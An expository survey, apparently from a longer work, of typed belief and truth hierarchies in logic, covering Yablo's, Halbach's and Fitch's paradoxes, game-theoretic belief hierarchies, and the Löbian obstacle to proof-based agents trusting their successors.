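Adding levels above the finite ones is safe partly because every descent through the ordinals ends. A step down from ω leads to a finite number, and only finitely many steps remain from there. The rule that beliefs may be only about lower levels doesn't guarantee that every descent ends, because a designer could number the levels with the negative integers, so that level −1 is above −2, which is above −3, and so on forever.

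Stephen Yablo published a paradox in 1985, and again in a short paper in 1993, that shows what can go wrong. It consists of an endless list of sentences:

- S₁: every sentence after this one in the list is untrue.
- S₂: every sentence after this one in the list is untrue.
- S₃: every sentence after this one in the list is untrue, and so on.

Suppose S₁ is true. Then S₂ and all later sentences are untrue. But if S₃ and all later sentences are untrue, S₂ is true. So S₁ cannot be true, and the same argument applies to every other sentence in the list. But if they are all untrue, then every sentence after S₁ is untrue, which makes S₁ true.

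*The Significance of Yablo's Paradox Without Self-Reference* (Forster, 2004) points out that the list obeys the rule about levels. If S₁ is at level −1, S₂ at level −2 and so on, each sentence is only about sentences at lower levels. Forster attributes the paradox to the lack of a bottom level. Graham Priest has argued that the paradox is circular, because a formal version uses the diagonal lemma to define the whole list. But even if Priest is right, the rule about levels does not exclude the list.

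The contradiction also depends on a step from "each" to "all". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* formalises the argument with two principles. One gives the content of Sₙ, and the other states that Sₙ is true if and only if what it says is so. If both principles are single sentences that begin "for every n", ordinary logic derives a contradiction. Jeffrey Ketland proved that replacing either principle with an infinite list of its instances makes the result consistent but ω-inconsistent. The contradiction returns with the ω-rule, which lets us infer "for every n" from a separate proof for each n.

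The principles for typed belief are also consistent when indices can be negative, as long as the principles are written out separately for each index. Any proof of a contradiction would use finitely many axioms and so mention finitely many indices, and the lowest could serve as the bottom level. This argument does not show that all the principles could be true together on their intended reading. It also does not apply once the agent has a variable index and general principles about all lower levels.

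In 1975, Kripke noted that one can construct an endless chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next one down, but he did not know whether this could produce ungrounded sentences. Albert Visser later studied descending truth predicates independently of Yablo. *Enayat Theories* (2019) notes that Visser's argument becomes Yablo's paradox if one ignores the indices.

Several writers assumed that Kripke's construction relied on the compactness theorem, which says that a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. Such a model may need non-standard numbers, which come after all the ordinary ones. In *Ungroundedness in Tarskian Languages*, Kripke (2019) explained that he had instead used Harrison's 1968 paper on pseudo-well-orderings. These orderings descend endlessly, but a wide class of definitions cannot pick out any of the descents. Kripke's chain has a standard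 model, so endless descent does not by itself cause a contradiction, or even ω-inconsistency.

Kripke came to see Yablo's paradox as a key to this result. Each sentence in Yablo's list states that all the sentences further down are untrue, and no assignment of truth values fits the list if the numbers are ordinary. The languages in Kripke's chain therefore cannot contain such a list with one sentence in each language. Forster suspected that the languages in Yablo's example have no coherent semantics. He may be right about those languages, but some endlessly descending chains do have a coherent semantics.

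Other vocabulary can also rule out an endless descent. Alexander considers theories that contain some basic facts about the ordinals that a program can describe. Each theory also has a program that lists the descriptions that are genuine according to any given lower theory, and it states that they are genuine. It can therefore describe an ordinal larger than all those listed. If all the theories are true, an endless descent of theories would produce an endless descent of ordinals, which is impossible. Alexander proves that without the vocabulary for ordinals, some endlessly descending orderings do have true theories, though the proof does not construct an example.

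An agent that starts from a stored knowledge base already has a bottom level, but there is no bottom level in an endless sequence of successor agents that must each trust the next.

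## Is it enough to stratify each notion, or each agent, separately?

An agent that believes "everything I believe at level n is true" uses two notions, belief and truth. So far the two have shared an index, since Bₙ and Trueₙ both cover the sentences of Lₙ. A weaker rule would stop each predicate from covering sentences that contain it, but let different predicates mix freely. This may seem enough to avoid paradox, because the knower's sentence κ is only about knowledge and "this sentence is not true" is only about truth.

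### Halbach's paradox

Halbach (2006), in *How Not to State the T-Sentences*, showed that this fails with only two predicates, True and N, where N means "it is necessary that". The theory consists of Robinson arithmetic and three principles:

- True(⌜p⌝) ↔ p, for every p that does not contain True
- N(⌜p⌝) → p, for every p that does not contain N
- from ⊢ p, infer ⊢ N(⌜p⌝), for every p that does not contain N

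The principle for True is consistent with arithmetic, and so are the two principles for N. The principles for N are Montague's assumptions about knowledge with the obvious restriction added, so N could also mean "the agent knows that". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that amounts to "it is not true that this sentence is necessary".

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ ¬True(⌜N(⌜D⌝)⌝) | diagonal lemma |
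| 2 | True(⌜N(⌜D⌝)⌝) ↔ N(⌜D⌝) | principle for True, since N(⌜D⌝) does not contain True |
| 3 | N(⌜D⌝) → ¬D | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | N(⌜D⌝) → D | soundness schema for N, since D does not contain N |
| 5 | ¬N(⌜D⌝) | from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | ¬True(⌜N(⌜D⌝)⌝) | from 2 and 5 |
| 7 | D | from 1 and 6 |
| 8 | N(⌜D⌝) | from 7 by necessitation, since D does not contain N |
| 9 | ⊥ | from 5 and 8 |

The restrictions never take effect, because the forbidden symbol is always inside a quotation. If D has the code 70, then N(⌜D⌝) is the sentence N(70), which does not contain the symbol True, although D does. In the same way, D applies True to a number and does not contain N.

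Replacing True with B₀ and N with B₁ turns D into γ, the sentence that causes a contradiction when a belief's index doesn't have to be higher than the indices of the beliefs inside it. That example put no restrictions on B₀ or B₁, but Halbach's proof shows that restricting each predicate to sentences that don't contain it is not enough to prevent the contradiction. What each predicate applies to still depends on the other, so a designer cannot interpret either one first.

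Halbach considers extending the restriction to symbols inside quotations. This would block line 2, because N(70) contains True indirectly. But a sentence can refer to another sentence by description. "The last entry in the inspector's log is necessary" contains True indirectly if that entry does, so the axioms of the theory would depend on what the inspector wrote. Sentences that quantify over other sentences are even harder to classify, and Halbach doubts that a mechanical procedure could list the axioms.

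Another option is to exclude both symbols from the principle for True. This makes the theory consistent, but it removes nearly every connection between truth and necessity. The theory has both predicates so that it can express claims such as "all analytic truths are necessary". It is also hard to know which other predicates to exclude.

### Petzolt's reply

Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, suggests instead replacing the soundness schema for N with N(N p → p) → N p, which is Löb's theorem written as a principle. Line 4 of Halbach's proof then has no justification.

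But whatever is necessary should also be true. If we add N p → True p for every p that does not contain True, the principle for True gives N p → p for those p, which is the soundness schema again. Necessitation then gives the knower paradox, with N in place of K. Banning indirect occurrences of True does not help, because the diagonal sentence here is "this sentence is not necessary", which does not mention truth even inside a quotation.

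Petzolt calls this a slightly changed version of Montague's paradox. It differs from Halbach's because N is not typed. Its principles exclude sentences that contain True, but not sentences that contain N. Petzolt argues that there is no reason to type N, because necessitation and N p → True p are consistent together without any restriction. Petzolt also argues that anyone who rejects N p → True p must accept that something is necessary but untrue. That does not follow, since a designer can leave out an axiom without adding its negation.

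Typing N immediately blocks Petzolt's proof, so the paradox illustrates the risk of leaving a notion untyped because its own axioms look safe. Halbach's paradox illustrates a different risk, that of typing notions one at a time.

### One ordering for all notions

In *The Knowability Argument and the Syntactic Type-Theoretic Approach*, Rosenblatt (2014) notes that the problem arises for any two or more predicates that satisfy the soundness schema and necessitation, if each is typed only against itself. The remedy is to put all the predicates in one sequence and let each cover only sentences built from earlier ones. If True comes before N, line 2 of Halbach's proof fails, because N(⌜D⌝) contains the later predicate N. If N comes before True, line 4 fails, because D contains True. The consistency proof that builds the levels from the bottom up still works.

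Rosenblatt objects that the order is arbitrary. The sequence could begin with truth, then necessity, then knowledge, then a second truth predicate, but any other order would do as well. We can avoid choosing an order by giving Trueₙ, Nₙ and Kₙ the same index and letting each cover the sentences whose indices are all below n. Unlike a ban on both symbols, this still lets us say "all analytic truths are necessary" about the sentences of any given level.

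Rosenblatt agrees that the shared index works technically but finds its motivation unclear. The level of a piece of knowledge might reflect how someone acquired it, but that explanation doesn't extend to necessity, which nobody acquires. The bottom-up construction offers a reason that applies whatever the predicate means, because the sentences the predicate covers already have truth values.

Rosenblatt prefers to give levels to truth alone and to treat knowledge and necessity as operators. "Known" then becomes "known to be true", or K Trueₙ(x). Perlis derived the knower paradox from a combination of this kind, but his sentence ρ contains the truth predicate, and a typed truth predicate does not apply to sentences that contain it. In this design, only the truth predicate applies to quoted sentences, so its index orders all the notions.

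### The knowability paradox

Some philosophers have typed knowledge to avoid a different paradox, which does not involve self-reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* describes a moderate form of antirealism on which every truth can be known:

p → ◊K p

Here ◊ means "it is possible that", and K p means that someone at some time knows p. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published an argument that this principle implies every truth is actually known. The argument came from an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church.

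Suppose nobody ever finds out whether the number of blocks in a warehouse was odd or even on a certain day. Let p be whichever answer is true. Then "p, and nobody knows p" is also true, so by the principle someone could know it. That person would know p and also know that nobody knows p. Since whatever people know is true, nobody would know p, which is a contradiction. Anyone who keeps the principle must therefore deny that there are unknown truths.

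Paseau (2008), in *Fitch's Argument and Typing Knowledge*, responds by assigning levels to knowledge. The unknown truth becomes p ∧ ¬K₀ p, and someone can know it at level 1. K₁(p ∧ ¬K₀ p) implies only K₁ p and ¬K₀ p, which contradict each other only if K₁ p implies K₀ p. So a defender of this response has to explain how someone could know a plain fact at level 1 when nobody knows it at level 0.

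On Paseau's account, the level of a piece of knowledge depends on how a person came to know it as well as on what they know. In his example, you know that either Giggs or Ronaldo scored the winning penalty in the 2008 Champions League final. I know that you know this and that Ronaldo missed, so I infer that it was Giggs. My knowledge that it was Giggs is one level above yours because my evidence includes a fact about what you know.

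In another example, from the typed belief theory, the agent can believe g ∧ ¬B₀ g at level 1, where g is Gödel's sentence about T₀, even though g belongs to pure arithmetic. But this shows only that the two levels can differ about some sentences, and g is very different from a fact about blocks.

Critics object that the only reason to type knowledge is to avoid the paradox. Raclavský (2018), in *The typing approach to Church-Fitch's knowability paradox and its revenge form*, replies with an argument from Bertrand Russell's theory of types. In that theory, propositions are built from parts, and a proposition that generalises over a range of propositions cannot belong to that range. Levels also make sense of Socrates' remark that he knows he knows nothing, since he can know at level 1 that he knows nothing at level 0.

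This is a good independent argument for levels, but not for denying that K₁ p implies K₀ p. Raclavský accepts that the typing rules do not settle whether the implication holds, and adds that knowing p requires a reason. If that reason is itself about someone's knowledge, then the knowledge of p belongs to a higher level. The escape from Fitch's argument depends on this claim about reasons.

In *Closure on Knowability*, Jago (2010) constructs a version of Fitch's argument that applies to typed knowledge. One of its assumptions is that knowing p at level 0 is equivalent to knowing at level 1 that p is true. Raclavský points out that "p is true" is equivalent to p, so the assumption amounts to K₀ p ↔ K₁ p, which defenders of typing already reject.

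An objection that Halbach raised in 2008 is harder to answer. It types knowledge and necessity separately and uses a sentence A that amounts to "necessarily, nobody knows this sentence at level 0":

A ↔ N(⌜¬K₀(⌜A⌝)⌝)

A contains K₀ only inside a quotation, so the typed knowability principle covers it. If A is true, someone could know A at level 0. But A implies that nobody could, so A is false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so nobody knows A at level 0. By necessitation, it is necessary that nobody does. This is equivalent to A, so A is also true, which is a contradiction.

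According to Rosenblatt, Paseau replied in 2009 that the same sentence produces a contradiction even without the knowability principle, if the soundness schema and necessitation hold for both predicates. The contradiction therefore comes from typing the two notions separately, and a shared ordering removes it. Paseau also suggested weakening the knowability principle, so that every truth is knowable at some level but not necessarily the lowest available one.

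Timothy Williamson noticed a problem with the weaker principle. Nobody could know, at any level, that "p, and nobody knows p at any level", so Fitch's argument seems to show that every truth is known at some level. Raclavský replies that an index is part of a symbol, not a variable. Turning it into a variable creates a new notion of knowledge, which needs its own levels. This reply avoids the conclusion, but it also prevents the defender from stating in a single sentence that every truth is knowable at some level.

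These difficulties matter less to the designer of a knowledge base, who doesn't need the knowability principle. One can also accept Fitch's argument as a proof that some truths are unknowable. Rosenblatt's design does not block the argument, because its knowledge operator has no levels, and he counts this as an advantage. Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, blocks the argument without levels by denying that an agent who can grasp two propositions can always grasp their conjunction.

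### Two agents who know about each other

Rosenblatt's general result also applies when the predicates are about different agents. Suppose we type knowledge separately for Bill and Sue, the two software agents that search for cool jazz. Neither agent's knowledge predicate covers sentences that contain that same predicate, but each covers sentences about the other agent's knowledge. Let β be the sentence "Bill does not know that Sue knows this sentence".

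β has the same form as γ, with Bill's knowledge in place of belief at level 0 and Sue's in place of belief at level 1. The proof for γ therefore works here too and ends in a contradiction, even though neither agent has knowledge about its own knowledge.

Bill and Sue therefore need a common system of levels. Each agent's knowledge at level n can include the other's knowledge below level n.

### Belief hierarchies in game theory

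Game theorists had already built such a system for probabilistic beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob are bidding for an oil field that may be rich or dry. Ann's bid depends on how likely she thinks the field is to be rich. It also depends on what she expects Bob to bid, which depends on what she thinks he believes about the field, what she thinks he believes about her beliefs, and so on. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations".

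Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, describes the construction that Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir published in 1985. Let X₀ be the set of possible facts about the world, here "rich" and "dry", and let Δ(X) be the set of probability distributions over a set X. For two players, the construction is

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ × Δ(Xₙ) × Δ(Xₙ)

An element of X₁ consists of a fact about the field, Ann's probabilities for the facts, and Bob's. For example, the field is rich, Ann gives this a probability of 0.7, and Bob gives it 0.4. Ann's second-order belief is a probability distribution over elements of X₁. It might give a probability of 0.7 to "the field is rich and Bob's probability for that is 0.4" and 0.3 to "the field is dry and Bob's probability for rich is 0.9". The orders of belief must agree, so her second-order belief must also give "rich" a total probability of 0.7, and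 she must be certain of her own first-order belief.

The construction is consistent for the same reason as the typed belief theory. Each set Xₙ is complete before anyone has beliefs about it, and a single number orders the beliefs of both players. Neither player can have a belief about a belief of the same or a higher order.

Infinite lists of beliefs are awkward to work with, so Harsanyi replaced each list with a single "type". Each of Ann's types has a probability distribution over the facts and Bob's types, and each of Bob's types has one over the facts and Ann's types. The finite orders of belief resolve this apparent circularity. Under the conditions that Mertens and Zamir assume, a version of Kolmogorov's extension theorem shows that a list of distributions that agree with one another, one for each finite order, determines exactly one distribution over the whole infinite structure.

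### What Ann believes Bob assumes

Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a configuration of beliefs that no model can contain:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

An assumption here is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. In the models, each player has a set of states, and in each state a player considers at least one of the other's states possible. Ann believes a claim about Bob if it holds in every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes it if those are also the only states of his in which it holds. The same definitions apply to Bob.

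Let W be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Ann's state x is in W if Bob rules out x in every state of his that she considers possible in x. Now suppose that in x she believes that Bob assumes she is in W.

- If x is in W, take any state of Bob that Ann considers possible. In that state, he considers every state in W possible, including x. But then x cannot be in W.
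- If x is not in W, then Ann considers possible some state of Bob in which he considers x possible. But in that state, he considers only states in W possible, so x must be in W.

So there is no such x. The model is still valid, but it has what Brandenburger and Keisler call a "hole". A model is complete for a language, in their sense, if for every nonempty set of one player's states that the language can define, the other player has a state in which they assume that set. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is complete for a language that can express W and a few related claims. They interpret this to mean that players with the game theorist's own tools can think about some statements they cannot assume.

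Types also have a kind of completeness, because every probability distribution over the other players' types can belong to some type. This does not conflict with the theorem, because having a type for every probability distribution is a different requirement from having a state of assumption for every set a language can define. The definition of W also does not distinguish orders of belief, because "Bob's assumption" covers everything he assumes about Ann, including what he assumes about this belief of hers. With levels, the sentence would become "Ann believes at level 3 that Bob assumes at level 2 that Ann believes at level 1 that Bob's level 0 assumption is wrong". This refers to two different assumptions of Bob's, so the argument about W fails.

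Weaker introspection does not remove the hole. In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) compares the paradox with Moore's puzzle about "it will rain, but I don't believe it". An agent without positive introspection can consistently believe that sentence. But even without positive introspection, Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes she is in W, because the proof needs only that each player always considers some state possible. Yamada traces the impossibility to the same diagonal construction as Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

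Adding agents between Ann and Bob does not help either. Yamada proves a version for any finite number of agents, in which Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes a similar claim. These results use belief operators, which normally have no diagonal sentences. The self-reference comes instead from defining W directly in terms of which states the players consider possible.

Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, combines this paradox with Yablo's. The result has an infinite sequence of pairs of players. In each pair, the first player believes that the second assumes that, in every later pair, the first player believes that the second's assumption is wrong. No pair's beliefs are about that pair. Karimi informally infers that a first player believes the second's assumption is right from the fact that she does not believe it is wrong. This does not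 follow, since she may have no opinion.

His formal version avoids this step by replacing the pairs with Ann and Bob on successive days. Suppose that every day, Ann believes that Bob assumes that on every later day she will believe his assumption is wrong.

- Suppose that, from some day on, she always believes his assumption is wrong. On that day, what she thinks he assumes about her is correct, so she does not believe that his assumption is wrong.
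- Suppose instead that on some day she does not believe his assumption is wrong. Then she considers it possible that he has her state right, so on every later day she does believe that his assumption is wrong. But the previous case rules this out.

If day 1 is level −1, day 2 is level −2 and so on, each assumption is only about beliefs at lower levels, but there is no lowest level. With a last day, the contradiction disappears. On that day, there are no later days for Bob's assumption to be about, so it rules nothing out and Ann does not believe that it is wrong. She does believe that his assumption on each earlier day is wrong.

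## Can a stratified agent trust its own reasoning or that of a successor?

A stratified agent does not trust the level at which it is reasoning. This becomes a practical problem when the agent has to decide whether to build a successor, either a new machine or a later version of itself, because the successor will act on conclusions the agent has not yet seen.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

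In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent simple enough that we can answer the question with logic. It has a goal G and a theory T, and it performs an action b only if it finds a proof in T of b → G, meaning "if I do b, the goal will be achieved". If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which we can assume is harmless. Suppose a warehouse robot works this way, and its goal is that no block ever breaks.

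The robot considers switching on a successor that has the same goal and design and reasons in a theory T′. Switching it on is an action too, so the robot needs a proof that no block will ever break if it does so. It can read the successor's program and prove that the successor will do b only if T′ proves b → G. So if the successor does b, then T′ proves b → G. If the robot can infer b → G from this, it can conclude G, because the successor has done b. But that inference is an instance of the soundness schema for T′, and the robot needs an instance for every action the successor might take.

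The robot could do without the schema if it predicted exactly what the successor would do and checked each action itself, but then it would hardly need a successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean principle, which rules this approach out. It requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict, based on general facts about the successor's design.

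Suppose the successor uses the robot's own theory T. Then T must prove "if T proves b → G, then b → G" for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves b → G for every b, including "push over the shelf". The robot could prove that no block ever breaks if it pushes over the shelf, so its rule would allow the push. A robot whose theory is true therefore cannot approve a successor with the same theory in this way. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, also applies to the robot's own future, since "stay switched on until tomorrow" is an action whose safety depends on proofs the robot will find then.

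### A chain that runs out

The typed belief theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … let the robot approve a successor with a weaker theory, since each theory above T₀ contains the soundness schema for the one below it. A robot that starts with T₃ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀.

| Robot | Its theory | Strongest theory in the chain that it can prove sound |
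|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | T₁ |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | None |

The first robot does not have to examine the whole line. Switching on the third robot is an action b like any other, which the second robot performs only after proving b → G in T₂, and the first robot accepts what T₂ proves. But the fourth robot cannot approve a successor that reasons as well as it does, or its own continued operation.

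Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its predecessor. For example, T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, but T₂ does not. The loss can affect less exotic questions too. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, proves for each particular starting number that a process called a Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but it does not prove the general statement that this happens for every starting number. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema also covers formulas with a variable, T₁ proves the general statement. A robot with T₁ could then approve a program that runs this process on any input, while its successor, with T₀, would have to approve one input at a time.

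Starting with a higher index delays the end of the descent but doesn't prevent it. A robot with T_ω can give its successor T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but both indices are finite, and a descent from any ordinal above ω also ends.

### Theories without a bottom

One possible fix is to use a chain of theories with no bottom. The first robot uses U₀, its successor uses U₁, and so on, where each Uₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory is defined in terms of the next.

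Unfortunately, all the theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Let I be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent", and suppose that Peano arithmetic proves I. Each Uₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But each Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, by the soundness schema. So every Uₙ is inconsistent, and I holds. This argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if Peano arithmetic proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves I, and since it proves only truths, I is true.

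Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the sequence by making Uₙ include the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁ only if a condition ψ(n) holds. Here ψ(n) means that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can decode the number and check ψ(n), so each theory gets the schema. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent. It therefore cannot prove the general fact that the argument about I relied on.

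The repaired theories are consistent if ZFC is, but each of them proves the false sentence "ZFC is inconsistent". Call this sentence Z, and suppose Peano arithmetic proves that every Uₙ proves Z. Then each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves Z, and Z can be derived in Uₙ by cases. If ψ(n) is true, Z follows from the soundness schema. If ψ(n) is false, n is the code of a contradiction in ZFC, and Z follows by checking it. So every Uₙ proves Z under the supposition, and by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic proves this without it. Albert Visser had used a similar trick, according to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, and the theories in his sequence also prove falsehoods.

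The flaw that gives the warehouse robots a false belief about set theory can also affect what they do. Suppose their goal is for one of them to deliver a certain block eventually, and each robot can either deliver it or leave it to a successor. The first robot reasons that its successor will either deliver the block or leave it to the next robot, but will leave it only after proving that one of them will deliver it. Because the first robot trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the block will be delivered either way and leaves the job to the successor. Every later robot reasons the same way, so none of them ever delivers the block. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

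Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* avoids the falsehoods by requiring less trust. The theory Fₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and a single axiom, "if ψ(n), then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent". For some goals, a robot only needs to know that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. Suppose Fₙ₊₁ proves that no block ever breaks, but one breaks on day 400. If a computer could simulate the warehouse, Peano arithmetic can prove that the block breaks. Fₙ₊₁ includes Peano arithmetic, so it proves both claims and is inconsistent. A robot that knows Fₙ₊₁ is consistent can therefore accept its proofs that something never happens. It cannot accept a proof that someone will eventually deliver a block, because the events of a single day cannot show that claim to be false.

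The proof that these theories are consistent is short:

1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false.
2. The axiom of Fₙ has no effect for this n, so Fₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. Fₙ₋₁ adds that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Fₙ₋₂ adds that Fₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on up to F₀.
3. ZFC can prove that all the theories in such a finite tower are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, F₀ is consistent", and therefore also "if F₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
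4. If F₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify that and would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, F₀ is too.
5. If a later theory Fₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Fₙ could verify that as well as proving the opposite, and the inconsistency would spread up to F₀.

Once we know that every Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, we also know that the axiom of every Fₙ is true. Each successor is still a little weaker than its predecessor, because the predecessor can prove that the successor is consistent and the successor cannot. But the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, never rises along the sequence and cannot fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

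### When an endless sequence exists

Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found that it can, even if all the theories are true extensions of Peano arithmetic. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove, for any such sequence, the general statement that each theory proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein's sequence fits this result, because Peano arithmetic can prove the statement for each theory separately but not for all of them together.

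More ambitious goals require more than consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for all t, …", where a computer can check the rest for any given t. It is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for every s there is a t such that …". *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* gives equivalences between these notions and soundness for particular kinds of statement. We can use these equivalences to determine what a robot would have to prove about its successor's theory.

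| Kind of goal | Example | What the robot must prove about the next theory | Can a program list an endless sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something holds at all times | No block ever breaks | Consistency | Yes |
| Something always happens sooner or later | Someone eventually fills every order | 1-consistency | Yes |
| Something holds at all times from some point on | After some day, no block ever breaks | 2-consistency | No |

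The "no" in the last row comes from a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh about theories that are 2-consistent. It rules out trusting all statements of this kind together, so a robot might still manage by trusting a few of them. Sequences for 2-consistency do exist, but they are too complicated for any program to list. How complicated they must be depends on how a formula encodes the theories. These sequences are little help to a line of robots in a world that a computer could simulate, because a program could list the robots' theories by running the simulation.

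Even where endless sequences exist, they are rather artificial. The known constructions generally use self-reference or tricks like ψ(n), and it is unclear whether anyone could build one from theories that mathematicians would choose for other reasons.

### One theory with an unknown number

Another proposal from 2013, parametric polymorphism, gives every robot the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and a weakened soundness schema: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves p, then p holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

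The robot's goal becomes "no block breaks during the next κ days". Its successor starts work tomorrow and acts only on proofs that no block will break for κ days from then. The weakened schema lets the robot conclude that no block will break for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If the robot also breaks no block today, that makes κ days, which is what it had to prove. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

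The theory is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new schema never applies. If the axioms are true when κ is n, so is everything that follows from them, and this makes the schema true when κ is n + 1. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the blocks are safe for any number of days, but the robot cannot, because it cannot prove that κ is not 3. It approves successors that might become unreliable after κ days only because its goal does not extend beyond that time. It is also unclear what κ should mean to a robot, and the scheme does not fit a goal with no deadline, such as eventually delivering the block.

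A later variant was meant to let the index range over infinite ordinals, so that a robot could prove that its line of successors would not end after finitely many steps. Its author then found a mistake in the proof, which subtracts 1 from the index whenever it applies the soundness schema. This is impossible for limit ordinals such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite size so great that ZFC cannot prove there is one, and used it to construct a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4. Everything the logic proves is true in the model, and their program produces a proof that a given sentence p means the same inside the model as outside it. Together these facts give "if p is provable, then p". Löb's theorem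 does not apply, because "provable" means provable without the large cardinal assumption, while the conclusion depends on that assumption. This is the same step as from T₁ to T₀. To handle a line of successors, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and used a variable for the position in the hierarchy, much like κ. Their work showed that existing software can carry out this kind of reasoning, but each step from a robot to its successor still goes down the hierarchy.

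### Knowing a successor's code and truthfulness

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proved that there is no infinite sequence of mechanical knowers in which each fully trusts the next, whatever theories they use. A mechanical knower is an agent for which a program can list everything it knows. One knower fully trusts, or "totally endorses", another if it knows programs that list the other's knowledge and knows that whatever the other knows is true. William Reinhardt had already shown that no mechanical knower can totally endorse itself.

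The proof uses programs as codes for ordinals. A program that prints nothing is a code for 0. A program that prints only that first program is a code for 1, and one that prints codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a code for ω. In general, a program that prints only codes is itself a code for the smallest ordinal above all those whose codes it prints. Alexander assumes that every knower knows that such a program is a code. Now suppose Ann totally endorses Bob.

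1. Ann knows of a program P that prints exactly the codes that Bob knows to be codes.
2. Ann knows that whatever Bob knows is true, so she knows that everything P prints really is a code.
3. She therefore knows that P is a code as well.

P is a code for an ordinal greater than any for which Bob knows a code. If we assign to each knower the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows codes, Ann's ordinal is greater than Bob's. An infinite sequence of endorsements would then require an infinite descent through the ordinals, as in Alexander's argument about endless descents of theories. The proof needs no diagonal sentence, and Alexander's language has no symbols for addition and multiplication. Fallenstein's endless sequence is not a counterexample, because each robot in it knows only that the next theory is consistent.

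Alexander treats the assigned ordinal as a measure of intelligence and uses the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer knows the code of what it designs and will presumably make sure that the new machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. It then totally endorses the new machine, which by the theorem must be less intelligent than its designer. Even someone who rejects this measure of intelligence must accept that a series of such designs ends.

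The weak step is the assumption that whoever designs a truthful machine also knows that it is truthful. A robot with T₀ can easily write a program that lists the theorems of T₁, because the extra axioms follow a simple pattern. If T₀ is true, T₁ is true as well, and it proves more. The robot has then designed a better mathematician than itself but lacks a proof that its creation is reliable. So the theorem limits how long machines can go on designing successors that they know to be truthful, but not how capable those successors can become. The measure also ignores speed. Alexander's knowers have unlimited time to list what they know, so a machine that needs a second for a proof gets the same ordinal as one that needs a century, provided that they know the same things in the end.

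Alexander himself points out another gap in the theorem. Two machines could design a third together, each writing half of the code and keeping that half secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not prevent the third machine from being more intelligent than both.

### Trust without a proof of soundness

Some people deny that Löb's theorem creates any obstacle to trust. An agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes that its logic leads to true conclusions about the world. It cannot prove this, because a logic does not determine what its symbols stand for. A chess program that has no rule for castling can reason without error and still be wrong about which moves its opponent can make. Only experience can justify the assumption. The assumption covers every proof in the same logic, whoever finds it, so the agent should accept a successor's proofs as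 readily as its own.

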